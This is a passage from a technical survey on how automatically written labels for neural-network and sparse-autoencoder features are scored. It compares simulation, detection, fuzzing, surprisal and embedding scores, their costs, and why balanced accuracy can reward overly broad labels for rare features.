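In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) preserved more of the correct labels by training 86 new transformers to follow known designs, 85 of them from compiled programs. During training, they replaced one component's activations on one input with those from a second input and checked the output. If the component was supposed to carry a particular variable, the output had to change as it would if that variable were changed in the program. If the component was supposed to do nothing, the output had to stay the same. They trained the 16 networks in their main evaluation until they passed both checks every time on held-out inputs. The resulting weights were much closer to those of ordinary trained networks than compiled weights are, although the idle components might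 still do something on inputs unlike those in training.

Researchers have mainly used these networks to test methods that locate a computation, not methods that describe it. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods for locating computations and found a clear difference between two that had looked similar in earlier work. They state that InterpBench is unsuitable for evaluating natural-language descriptions, and that each network performs only one task, so its features are too few to overlap as they do in a language model. More recent work, including *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), still uses such programs as known computations, but not to test labels.

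### Planted features without words

Overlap between features is easier to create without a working network. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate artificial internal states directly. The main version has 16,384 planted features, each a random direction. Each state is the sum of the active features' directions, weighted by their strengths. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, much as "legal citation" implies "legal text". Researchers know the planted directions, so they can check how many of them an SAE finds when trained only on the states.

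Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used this data to test the scores researchers use to compare SAEs. He trained 35 SAEs and built a perfect one from the planted directions and their true activations. One score, spurious correlation removal (SCR), starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, such as that all doctors are male. The researcher switches off the SAE features most closely tied to the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears.

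SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones when ten features were switched off, which is the usual setting. With 500 switched off, SAEs that had recovered the planted directions better tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64). Researchers working only with real language models could not have seen this directly, because they would have had no perfect SAE to compare with.

Another score, sparse probing, which measures how well a few SAE features can identify a concept, did better. Its rank correlation with the recovery of planted directions was between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the settings. But when the probe could use 16 SAE features to identify a single planted one, the test was too easy to distinguish the SAEs well. Nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their actual recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

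SynthSAEBench can't be used to test label scores this way. Its planted features overlap realistically, but they are random directions with no associated text, so an explainer has nothing to read and there is no English label to find. FIND has English labels but no learned features.

### From planted features to learned ones

A method that fails on a simple planted case will probably fail on a real one, but success on the simple case is much weaker evidence that the method will succeed on a real one. *TracrBench* (2024), which used language models to write more programs for compiled transformers, makes this argument about compiled weights and concludes that they are suitable for testing methods but not for developing them. Lindner and colleagues call such tests a "minimum bar".

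Features that respond to several unrelated things are the main reason for caution. None of the test cases here resembles the neuron that Anthropic described, which is active on everything from academic citations to Korean text. The closest are 60 functions in FIND that respond to two concepts, such as winter sports and botany. Even these can be described completely in a few words, and the grading may not require a complete description. If five of the ten questions concerned each concept, a label that named only winter sports would give the right answer to five, and guessing the rest would bring the score to about 67%.

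Results may not even carry over from one set of planted features to another. When Chanin varied the synthetic data in reasonable ways, the rank correlation between SCR and the true quality of the SAEs ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Some of this variation is noise, because he ran each version only once. Still, a researcher who had used only the most favourable version would have concluded that SCR was an excellent score.

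Function-naming benchmarks such as REFORGE also favour easy cases, because harder functions tend to drop out during matching, but researchers can count how many drop out. They cannot measure what share of a language model's features resemble FIND's functions, because there is no list of the model's real features.

An alternative is to use real components that experts have already explained. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compares an AI agent's explanations with those of human researchers and finds that apparent agreement can hide problems with the evaluation. The experts may also be wrong. Lindner and colleagues cite a well-known account of how models learn from context that later work had to revise, even for small models.

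On real features, researchers can at least be fairly sure that some labels are wrong. They can shuffle the labels, so that each feature gets one written for another feature, and check that the scores fall sharply. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, did this for a score based on predicting activations from a label. Over 49 features, the predictions had an average correlation with the true activations of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the scorer was clearly using the labels. But shuffling would usually give a legal-citations feature a label like "recipes", and hardly ever one like "legal text", so the test shows little about whether the score can detect a label that is nearly right.

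## Predicting a feature's activity from its label

Chen's shuffled labels scored near zero because they were no use for predicting where a feature was active. Most scores for feature labels likewise treat a label as good if a reader can predict from the label alone where the feature is active. The reader is usually a language model, and its predictions are compared with the feature's recorded activations, so nobody has to know the right label.

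Features suit this kind of test better than functions do. A feature's response to a text is one number per token, so predictions are easy to check. A function may take several inputs, change data elsewhere in memory and call other functions. Nobody could predict all of that from a name like `handle_options`.

### Simulation

In simulation, the scorer receives the label and an excerpt, and predicts the activation on every token as a rating from 0 to 10, where 10 is the strongest. William Saunders devised the method for OpenAI's neuron-labelling project. OpenAI's software averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the scorer gives each one, so a token with equal chances of a 6 and an 8 gets a 7.

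The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the true activations, with the tokens from all test excerpts pooled:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the true activation on token $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ is the prediction, and the bars mark averages. If the feature is inactive throughout an excerpt, the correlation for that excerpt alone is undefined, because the true activations don't vary. The excerpt still counts when excerpts are pooled, and predicting zeros on it raises the score. Pooling also gives a scorer some credit for recognising which excerpts are active, even if it picks the wrong tokens within them.

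OpenAI added a calibration step that rescales the predictions to the neuron's real range. Chen shows that this step doesn't change the score whenever the fitted slope is positive, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

Researchers usually run simulation on a mix of the strongest-activating excerpts and random ones. According to Paulo and colleagues, they do so mainly to save money, since hundreds of excerpts per feature would cost too much. (The choice also affects how broad labels score.)

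In OpenAI's study, a label that scored 0.8 accounted for most of its neuron's strongest activity, according to GPT-4. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label based on the neuron's activations on them. Larger explainer models also did better, though people still wrote better labels than GPT-4. The method worked poorly on neurons in larger models, possibly because those models' later layers are harder to explain.

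Typical scores were low. Chen reports a pooled correlation of 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions across 400 neurons from OpenAI's release. Paulo and colleagues found a median score of 0.29 for SAE features with labels written by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and 0.36 with labels written by a person. Random labels scored −0.02. The SAE scores come from different excerpts and a different scorer, so they don't show by themselves that SAE features are easier to label than neurons.

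### Detection and fuzzing

Detection requires one yes-or-no answer per excerpt instead of a number per token. Paulo and colleagues argue that this loses little information. An SAE feature is active so rarely that most of the variation in its activations comes from whether it is active at all. Predicting the feature's average strength wherever it is active, and zero elsewhere, would capture most of that variation.

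The scorer receives the label and five unmarked excerpts in random order, and returns a list such as 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. Paulo and colleagues repeat this until they have answers for 100 active and 100 inactive excerpts. They rank a feature's active excerpts by strength and take ten from each tenth of the ranking, so weak activations count as much as strong ones.

A common summary of the answers is balanced accuracy:

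$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

$TP$ is the number of active excerpts the scorer correctly accepts, out of $P$, and $TN$ is the number of inactive ones it correctly rejects, out of $N$. The averaging matters when the two groups differ in size. In 2024, EleutherAI's first version of detection used 50 active excerpts and 20 inactive ones. A scorer that always answered yes would have been right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would have been 0.5, the same as guessing. Researchers who can read the scorer's confidence in each answer often report AUROC instead.

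Fuzzing again tests the label on individual tokens. The scorer still receives five excerpts, but some tokens in each are marked, and it answers yes for an excerpt only if every marked token fits the label. In the correct excerpts, the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. The name comes from software testing, where fuzzing means feeding a program random or malformed input.

There are at least two ways to make the incorrect items, and they test different things. EleutherAI's first version marked some of the inactive tokens in an active excerpt. The excerpt still fitted the label, so the scorer had to notice that the marks were in the wrong place, and EleutherAI reports that the scorer failed completely at this. Neuronpedia describes its fuzzing score as using inactive excerpts with random marks. These are easier to reject because both the marked words and the topic are usually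 wrong.

On Paulo and colleagues' features, random labels had a median score of 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing. Llama 70B's labels had median scores of 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, and the human-written labels did about as well.

### One excerpt, three tests

Suppose we measure the activity of the feature from the running example on the sentence "The judge cited Marbury v. Madison before lunch", treating each word as one token. The activations and predictions below are invented. The predictions show what a scorer might return for the right label, "legal citations", and for the broad label, "legal text".

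| | The | judge | cited | Marbury | v. | Madison | before | lunch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "legal citations" | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "legal text" | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In simulation, the correlation over these eight tokens is 0.95 for "legal citations" and 0.58 for "legal text". "Legal text" scores lower because it also covers "judge" and "cited".

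In detection, the scorer receives the sentence without marks. It would answer yes with either label, and both answers are right.

For fuzzing, suppose one copy of the sentence has "Marbury v. Madison" marked. Both labels correctly lead to a yes. A second copy has "The", "cited" and "lunch" marked. Both labels lead to a no, because "lunch" is neither a citation nor legal language. The answers for the second copy would have differed only if its marks had happened to fall on "judge" and "cited" alone.

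### Surprisal and embedding scores

Paulo and colleagues also tried two scores that need no yes-or-no answers. Surprisal scoring measures how much a label helps a language model predict the text itself. For an excerpt $x$ and a label $z$, they compute

$$V(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives the excerpt after reading a description, and $z_0$ is a stock description, "Various unrelated sentences". Subtracting the second term allows for the fact that some excerpts are easy to predict whatever the description. If "legal citations" raises an excerpt's log probability from −80 to −74, $V$ is 6. If it lowers a recipe's from −75 to −77, $V$ is −2. The score is the AUROC of $V$.

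Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query. A model with 400 million parameters embeds the label and each excerpt, and the cosine similarity between the two embeddings is the excerpt's score. The label's final score is again an AUROC. A model with seven billion parameters gave much the same results.

The embedding score works best when a label names a topic. One label in Paulo and colleagues' set described logical operators and conjunctions, and with it the simulation scorer correctly picked out "plus" in a sentence about installation costs. The label scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, because a sentence about installation costs is not similar in meaning to a description of conjunctions.

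### Costs

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring one feature on 100 excerpts with each method. The token counts below are per feature, and the prices are per 100,000 features.

| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Price with Llama 70B | Price with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
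| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding scoring needs about 4,000 input tokens per feature, which costs roughly $50 per 100,000 features. The prices are out of date, but the token counts still show the relative cost.

The cheaper form of simulation requires the probabilities a model gives to tokens inside its prompt. The companies behind the leading closed models did not provide these, so anyone using such a model had to simulate one token at a time. The choice of scorer also matters more for simulation than for detection or fuzzing. Claude and Llama gave the same labels similar detection and fuzzing scores, but the median simulation score was 0.33 with Claude and 0.29 with Llama. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the price of detection or fuzzing on Llama with the price of simulation on Claude. Simulation one token at a time is then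 more than 300 times as expensive.

### What pipelines use now

Simulation has become the less common choice for SAE features. Delphi, EleutherAI's software library, still includes a version of OpenAI's simulator, but the example in its documentation, *Automated Interpretability*, scores labels by detection and reports F1. Delphi can also make detection harder by searching for inactive excerpts similar in meaning to the active ones. *Automating interpretability with agents* (Parkhamchuk and Payne) describes Delphi as the current standard for labelling SAE features.

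Neuronpedia stores fuzzing scores, which it describes as using 100 active and 100 inactive excerpts. However, the stored runs that Chen examined for one GPT-2 SAE each contain 20 active excerpts and only five inactive ones, so one wrong answer on an inactive excerpt changes the balanced accuracy by 0.1. Language-model scorers averaged 0.838 over 1,001 of these runs, but Chen also found cues in the items that reveal answers without the label.

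*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of detection to compare whole SAEs. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the steps. The scorer reads 14 excerpts of 21 tokens each and lists the ones it expects to activate the feature. An excerpt counts as active if the feature's activation on it exceeds 1% of the feature's recorded maximum. Ten of the 14 excerpts are random, and the score is plain accuracy. If the random excerpts are all inactive, a scorer that listed no excerpts would get 0.71. A SAEBench score of 0.75 would then be barely better than what a scorer could get without a label, whereas a balanced accuracy of 0.75 is halfway between chance and a perfect score.

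*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes detection stricter. For each feature, it uses up to 50 active excerpts and 50 random inactive ones, and then a second set of up to 50 inactive excerpts on which a similar feature is active. Two open models each write labels, and each tests the other's labels.

Researchers can use the same name for scores they compute differently. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) define simulation as a prediction for each token, but in the prompt they print, they ask for one number per text. A score from that prompt would be closer to detection with graded answers. Their detection test uses the ten excerpts that activate the feature most strongly and ten random excerpts where it is inactive, while Paulo and colleagues sample from the whole range of activation strengths.

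### Where the scores disagree

Paulo and colleagues computed all five scores for 800 labels of features in Google's Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores.

| | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Fuzzing | | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

The scores can be roughly ordered by how much they depend on finding the right tokens rather than on the excerpt as a whole, with simulation at one end and embedding and surprisal at the other. Adjacent scores in this order correlate fairly well, but simulation and surprisal barely correlate. The correlations also depend on the experimental set-up. In EleutherAI's earlier experiments, fuzzing and detection were uncorrelated for labels written from randomly sampled excerpts, perhaps partly because that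 version of fuzzing used harder incorrect items.

A label that names the right tokens but leaves out the context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. Suppose a feature is active on the word "is", but only in formal explanations, and its label is only "the word 'is'". In fuzzing, the correct items have "is" marked, so the scorer accepts them. The incorrect items have random tokens marked, which are rarely "is", so the scorer rejects nearly all of them. In detection, no tokens are marked, so the scorer has to accept every excerpt that contains "is". If half of the inactive excerpts contain it, balanced accuracy falls to 0.75.

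A feature in Gemma shows the same pattern. Its label, which described verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer correctly accepted an excerpt when "is needed" was marked in a sentence about the web-shop software Magento, but wrongly judged the same excerpt inactive without the marks. It also accepted inactive sentences, such as one in which a neuroscientist "calls the research a technologic tour de force". The label fits a verb in almost any sentence, so it did little to help the scorer tell active sentences from inactive ones.

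Detection reveals the missing context here because linking verbs are so common. It would be much less likely to reveal missing context for the feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Few randomly drawn excerpts contain "stop", so the label "the word stop" would produce few false positives.

Fuzzing can also be too easy compared with simulation. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Marked web addresses are easy to tell from other marked text, but in simulation the scorer had to work out which parts of an address activate the feature, which the label didn't specify.

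### What a high score means

A high score on any of these tests means that a particular scorer could use the label to predict the feature's activity on the chosen inputs. OpenAI warns that even a high-scoring label could do very poorly on texts unlike those in the test, because the label describes a correlation and not the mechanism behind it.

The score also depends on how easily the scorer can apply the label. Parkhamchuk and Payne asked interpretability researchers to label features by hand, with attention to edge cases. For one feature, the label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while a researcher's label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the researchers' labels better and think the scorer misapplied them because of their qualifications. That is their judgement of quality, but adding two similar phrases to a label shouldn't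 lower its score by nearly 40 points if the score depends only on accuracy.

None of the five scores measures how a feature affects the model's output. EleutherAI describes a feature that is active on various function words and punctuation marks but makes the model more likely to write "she" or "her". An accurate label would describe it as promoting gendered pronouns. To use that label in detection, the scorer would have to work out from the preceding words where the model was about to favour such a pronoun, which is much harder than recognising a topic. Paulo and colleagues' "reputation" feature, which is also easier to describe by its effect on output, scored only 0.6 on detection.

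Parkhamchuk and Payne judged that seven of the 50 features they checked had this kind of output role and that Delphi's labels had missed it. For one of them, a researcher wrote that the feature anticipates a next token related to applications. This label scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input text scored 85.5%. Both labels could be accurate, but detection tests only how well a label describes the input. To check the researcher's label, someone would have to change the feature's activation and see whether this changes how likely the model's next words are to relate to applications.

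## Why a label that is too broad can still score well

The feature in the running example is inactive on 99% of excerpts, but a detection test usually has about as many active excerpts as inactive ones. The inactive excerpts in the test are mostly recipes, sports reports and other text that any label about law would exclude. A label can therefore cover far too much text and still lead to few mistakes.

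### The running example in numbers

Suppose a scorer applies each of the three labels perfectly to all 10,000 excerpts, so that every error is due to the label.

| | "Legal citations" (right) | "Legal text" (broad) | "Supreme Court citations" (narrow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.985 | 0.75 |

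"Legal text" selects 400 excerpts, and the feature is inactive on 300 of them. Precision compares those 300 errors with the 400 selected excerpts, so it is low. Balanced accuracy compares them with all 9,900 inactive excerpts:

$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{100}{100} + \frac{9{,}600}{9{,}900}\right) \approx 0.985$$

F1 and correlation both rank the narrow label above the broad one, while balanced accuracy ranks the broad label far higher. People can reasonably disagree about which label is more useful, but a reader who saw only the broad label's balanced accuracy of 0.985 would be unlikely to guess that three quarters of the cases it covers are false positives.

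Running a scorer on 10,000 excerpts per feature is expensive, so researchers use samples. With 50 active and 50 random inactive excerpts, "legal text" is right about 98.5% of the time on average. In roughly one test in five, there is no legal text among the inactive excerpts, so the broad label scores exactly as well as the right one. With only ten random inactive excerpts, the number van der Ben and colleagues used, this would happen in almost three tests out of four.

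Reporting F1 instead of balanced accuracy doesn't help if half of the sample is active. The sample would then contain 50 true positives and an average of 1.5 false positives, giving a precision of about 0.97 and an F1 of about 0.985. On the full collection, the same label has an F1 of 0.40.

Now suppose all 50 inactive excerpts come from the 300 legal texts. A scorer with the label "legal text" would answer yes every time and be right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. A scorer with the narrow label would be right 75% of the time in either test.

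### Two checks on the scores themselves

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng examined which scores can detect labels that are too broad or too narrow. They first showed that 19 existing evaluation methods fit a common framework, in which a score is a function $s(a_k, c_t)$ of two lists. The list $a_k$ contains the activation of neuron $k$ on each of $n$ inputs, and $c_t$ records whether label $t$ applies to each input.

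Within this framework, evaluation methods differ in the formula for $s$ and in the inputs they use. An input can be a whole text or image, or something smaller such as a token or pixel. The judgment of where the label applies can come from a person, a language model or an annotated dataset. In OpenAI's simulation, for example, a language model supplies $c_t$ for each token, and the formula for $s$ is correlation.

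In image research, people often judge a label by whether it fits the images that activate a neuron most strongly. This measures only recall, because it ignores whether the label also fits other images. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active on cats and dogs. The label "animal" would get a perfect score, even if the neuron were inactive on bears and flamingos in the same collection.

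They then devised two checks, each of which starts from a label known or assumed to be right and damages its list. The missing-labels test imitates a narrow label by deleting about half of the inputs to which the label applies:

$$c^-_i = \begin{cases} c_i & \text{with probability } 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The extra-labels test imitates a broad label. If the right label applies to $m$ inputs, the test adds about $m$ more at random:

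$$c^+_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_i = 1 \\ 1 & \text{with probability } \dfrac{m}{n-m} \text{ if } c_i = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the running example, each inactive excerpt would have about a 1% chance of being added. The damaged label would have a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.5, so it would be less broad than "legal text".

A valid score should fall after either kind of damage. The team rescaled every score to a maximum of 1 and counted the neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001. They ran the tests on eight sets of neurons from image and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of neurons on average in every test. The table gives the averages over the eight sets of real neurons.

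| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when labels were added | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | No |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | No |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | No |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 88% | 60% | No |
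| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | No |

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs where the neuron is active and the label applies, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off for a "yes" changes. Cosine similarity compares the lists $a_k$ and $c_t$ directly, so it does not depend on how labels are worded.

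A metric that passes a test on average can still do poorly on a particular model. In one image classifier, F1 fell for only 57% of neurons when labels were missing. Some metrics that failed on average did even worse on language models. On the output neurons of two GPT-2 models, balanced accuracy fell for only about 10% of neurons when labels were added, and AUROC fell for fewer than half.

The failures also depend on the 0.001 threshold. In one image classifier, adding labels lowered balanced accuracy by more than 0.001 for 23% of neurons, but by more than 0.0001 for nearly all. So a broad label does lower balanced accuracy, but often by so little that a few scorer mistakes would hide the difference.

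### Why rare features cause the problem

The size of the fall depends on how often a neuron is active. Oikarinen and colleagues worked this out for a neuron that matches its concept perfectly and is active on a fraction $\gamma$ of inputs. The extra-labels test then adds $\gamma n$ false positives to a pool of $(1-\gamma)n$ inactive inputs. Balanced accuracy gives that pool half of the weight, so it changes by

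$$\Delta_{\text{BA}} = -\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

F1 always falls from 1 to 2/3, because precision drops to one half however rare the neuron is.

| Share of inputs on which the neuron is active | Fall in balanced accuracy | Fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.056 | 0.333 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.333 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.333 |

Results on real networks fit this explanation. One dataset contains bird photographs annotated with details such as wing colour, and the team kept only concepts that apply to at least 5% of the images. On neurons for these concepts, balanced accuracy fell every time the team added labels. SAE features are usually much rarer. If a feature is active on 0.325% of inputs, the density Neuronpedia lists for a legal-citations feature, doubling the label's coverage lowers balanced accuracy by less than 0.002.

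Top-and-random sampling makes a rare feature look common. In these experiments, half of each sample came from the 0.2% of inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, and the other half was random. Suppose a researcher tests "legal text" on 25 top excerpts and 25 random ones, and treats activations as on or off. On average, fewer than one of the random excerpts would be legal text that doesn't activate the neuron, so the correlation would be about 0.97 instead of 0.49.

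OpenAI's neuron scores came from this kind of sample. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found that some labels OpenAI had scored very highly had relatively low F1 scores. Oikarinen and colleagues later attributed this to the sampling.

They also point out that researchers can oversample active inputs if they correct for it afterwards. In the running example, a sample of 50 active and 50 inactive excerpts contains half of all active excerpts but only one in 198 of the inactive ones. Each active excerpt should therefore count twice and each inactive one 198 times. The average of 1.5 false positives then counts as about 300, and precision is close to its true value of 0.25.

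The correction removes the bias on average, but a small sample still gives an unreliable estimate. The estimated precision is 1 with no false positives, 0.34 with one, and 0.20 with two. A stable estimate for a rare feature requires hundreds of inactive excerpts.

Token F1 for function names has a similar weakness. It compares a proposed name with one reference name and doesn't measure how many other functions the proposal would also fit, so `get` can score 0.5 for `get_user_name` even though it would fit thousands of other functions equally well.

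### Ranking right labels above wrong ones

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also checked how well each score picks out the right label. They mostly used output neurons, whose meanings are known because training ties each one to an image class or a token. They scored every neuron with every label in a set, then used AUPRC again to measure how consistently the right pairs ranked above the wrong ones. A perfect score would get an AUPRC of 1, and random guessing would get close to 0.

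Correlation had the highest average over ten set-ups, at 0.88. With top-and-random sampling, it scored only 0.66. Balanced accuracy scored 0.80, almost as high as F1 at 0.81, even though it had failed the extra-labels test.

Balanced accuracy probably did so well because most of the wrong labels were far from correct. The detailed results for one image classifier support this. The team first used the classifier's 1,000 classes, then added 400 broader categories, each with its own neuron and label.

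| Score | 1,000 classes | With 400 broader categories added |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.08 |

When the check used only the original classes, even recall looked like an excellent score. Chen used this easier kind of check by shuffling labels between features.

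The team acknowledges that output neurons may differ from those deeper in a network, so the ranking results call for some caution. They also found a weakness in cosine similarity that neither of the two checks had revealed. When they added 1 to every activation, its ranking result fell to nearly zero, while the other scores did not change. They recommend using correlation instead.

The missing-labels and extra-labels tests change the record of which inputs a label applies to, but not the label's wording. The extra-labels test also adds inputs at random, whereas a broader label in English would add related ones. In an appendix, the team therefore replaced each class with the smallest category that contains it in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. F1 and correlation fell for more than 99% of neurons, but recall never fell.

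The same scores fail with real categories as with random additions, and Oikarinen and colleagues call the two sets of results essentially identical. But some of the percentages are very different. Balanced accuracy fell for 65% of neurons with the real categories and for none with the random additions. A likely reason is that many real categories are more than twice as large as the class they replace, so they cause more false positives.

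Even this version assumes that everyone agrees on where a label applies. In an actual pipeline, a language model has to decide that from the label's wording, and its mistakes add to the label's own.

### Hard counterexamples

A better formula cannot detect an overly broad label if the sample contains none of the excerpts that would expose it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that responds to the programming language Dart but that Neuronpedia labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to match that label did not activate the feature at all. A JavaScript tutorial would show the label to be wrong, but a random sample of web pages would include few programming tutorials of any kind, so it would hardly ever reveal the error.

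One of the two main ways to find such hard counterexamples is to search the inactive excerpts for those most similar in meaning to the active ones. For the running example, this should return contracts, statutes and court reports without citations. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, built a method of this kind because existing labels tended to be too broad. They report that testing with similar sentences exposed biases in earlier labelling methods.

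Ma and colleagues also had the explainer write labels with a fixed structure of separate components and refine them in repeated steps organised as a tree. Both changes improved the labels in their evaluation. Any method that revises labels should use different counterexamples for revision and for the final score. Otherwise, an explainer could score well by excluding only the particular excerpts used for revision.

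The other way is to use excerpts that activate neighbouring features, which have similar directions and often respond to related text. If a neighbour of the legal-citations feature is active on statutes, its excerpts are good counterexamples for "legal text". They reflect distinctions the SAE has learned, which may differ from those a person would think of.

In 2024, EleutherAI scored labels using the strongest excerpts of each feature's ten nearest neighbours as the inactive examples. Balanced accuracy dropped from above 80% to about chance, and it recovered as the neighbours became more distant. Part of the drop was probably an artefact, because similar features are often active on the same text and EleutherAI had not removed the excerpts where both were active. A scorer that correctly recognised the feature in one of those excerpts would have been marked wrong.

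*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this error by using only excerpts on which the neighbour is active and the tested feature is not. It also reports results for hard and random counterexamples separately. This is more informative than a single average because a label that does well only on the random ones is probably too broad.

The two searches can find different mistakes. For example, the label "the word stop" is too broad for the feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A search by meaning would return excerpts about similar topics, but many of them may not contain "stop". A neighbouring feature might be active on "stop" in road signs or bus timetables, and those excerpts would show that the label is too broad. A plain search for the word would show this too.

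Hard counterexamples can also show that a label names the wrong thing altogether. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to construct counterexamples for features that seemed to represent reasoning. None of the features met the paper's criteria for genuine reasoning.

### How the choice of counterexamples affects the score

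A score on hard counterexamples doesn't estimate how often a label is right on ordinary text. "Legal text" scores 98.5% with random inactive excerpts and 50% with legal ones, but its actual precision is 25%. A test that mixes the two kinds of excerpt could score it almost anywhere between those two scores, depending on the mix. The narrow label scores 75% on any mix, so the researcher's choice of mix largely determines which label scores higher. The narrow label scores higher when more than half of the inactive excerpts are legal text.

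Hard counterexamples don't test whether a label misses active excerpts. If researchers choose or train an explainer only by its score on hard counterexamples, it can raise that score by writing narrower labels. To prevent this, the active excerpts in the test have to cover the full range of the feature's activity. If the test included only the strongest active excerpts, and those all cited the Supreme Court, the label "Supreme Court citations" would get a perfect score with any set of counterexamples.

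Comparisons between labels are fair only if every label is tested on the same counterexamples. If a researcher chose inactive excerpts for their similarity to each label, rather than to the feature's active excerpts, "legal text" would be tested on contracts and statutes, while "Supreme Court citations" would be tested on news stories about the court. The researcher wouldn't know which test was harder, so the scores couldn't be compared fairly.

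Some hard counterexamples reveal a flaw in the feature, not in the label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a feature's "sensitivity" as how reliably it activates on texts similar to those that already activate it. To measure this, Tian, Tian and Hu had language models write similar texts without using a label. A feature with low sensitivity fails to activate on many texts that seem to belong to its concept.

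If 20 of the 9,900 inactive excerpts in the running example were also legal citations, the label "legal citations" would still have a precision of 0.83 on the full collection, and it would be right 99.9% of the time in a test with 50 random inactive excerpts. But a test with the 50 most similar inactive excerpts would probably include all 20, which would lower the score to 80%. There may be no short label that does better, because the feature is active on some legal citations and not on others.

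How researchers cut and mark excerpts can also affect the score. If hard counterexamples come from a different source than the active excerpts, a scorer may be able to tell them apart without using the label, as Chen found for stored fuzzing tests.

### Broad labels and vague labels

Whether a label is too broad can depend on the cut-off for calling a feature active. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is also weakly active on similar bridges, so "the Golden Gate Bridge" is too narrow if any activation counts, while "bridges" is too broad if only strong activations count. A label such as "the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly other bridges" would describe both the strong and weak activations, but it would earn no credit on a yes-or-no test for stating the difference in strength.

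*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) shows that a yes-or-no test can miss a label's errors about activation strength. The experiment gave each of 80 artificial features a correct label and a reversed one. Both labels identified the same examples as active but differed on which of them were more strongly active. A scoring rule designed to use activation strength scored the correct label higher for all 80 features. The yes-or-no and fuzzing-style rules did so for at most 22.

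"Legal text" is broad, but most readers would agree on where it applies. A label such as "important words" is vague because each scorer has to decide what counts as important, so the score depends on the scorer as well as the label. Suppose the legal-citations feature had this label. One scorer might accept any excerpt with names and numbers, which could include 90 of the 100 active excerpts and 3,000 of the inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.80. Another might find important words in every excerpt and get 0.50.

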